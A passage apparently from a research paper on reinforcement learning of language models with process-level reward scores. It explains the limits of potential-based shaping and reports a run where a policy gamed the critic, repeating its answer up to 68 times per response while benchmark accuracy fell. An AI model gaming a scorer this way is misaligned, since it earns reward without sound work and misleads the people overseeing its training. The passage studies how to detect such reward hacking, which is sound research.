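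Potential-based shaping avoids the problem because it can't change the goal, but this also limits what the policy can learn from it. If the outcome reward is for a correct final answer, flawed reasoning that reaches the answer by luck still earns the full reward, whatever its steps score. If there is no outcome reward, every reply to a prompt earns the same total and the policy has nothing to learn. Developers who want sound reasoning, or whose tasks have no checkable result, have to use the scores themselves as the reward, and the policy will then also learn from the scorer's mistakes. They also need a separate way to check the reasoning, since a policy trained for high scores may get them without reasoning well.

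Even checking the critic's scores against correct answers can fail to reveal the damage. In the run that peaked at 29.2%, the critic's average raw score stayed within 0.075 of the true success rate on the training problems throughout, while accuracy on AIME 2026 fell to 16.2%. A clearer sign was the number of times each response stated its own answer, which rose from about 2 to 68.
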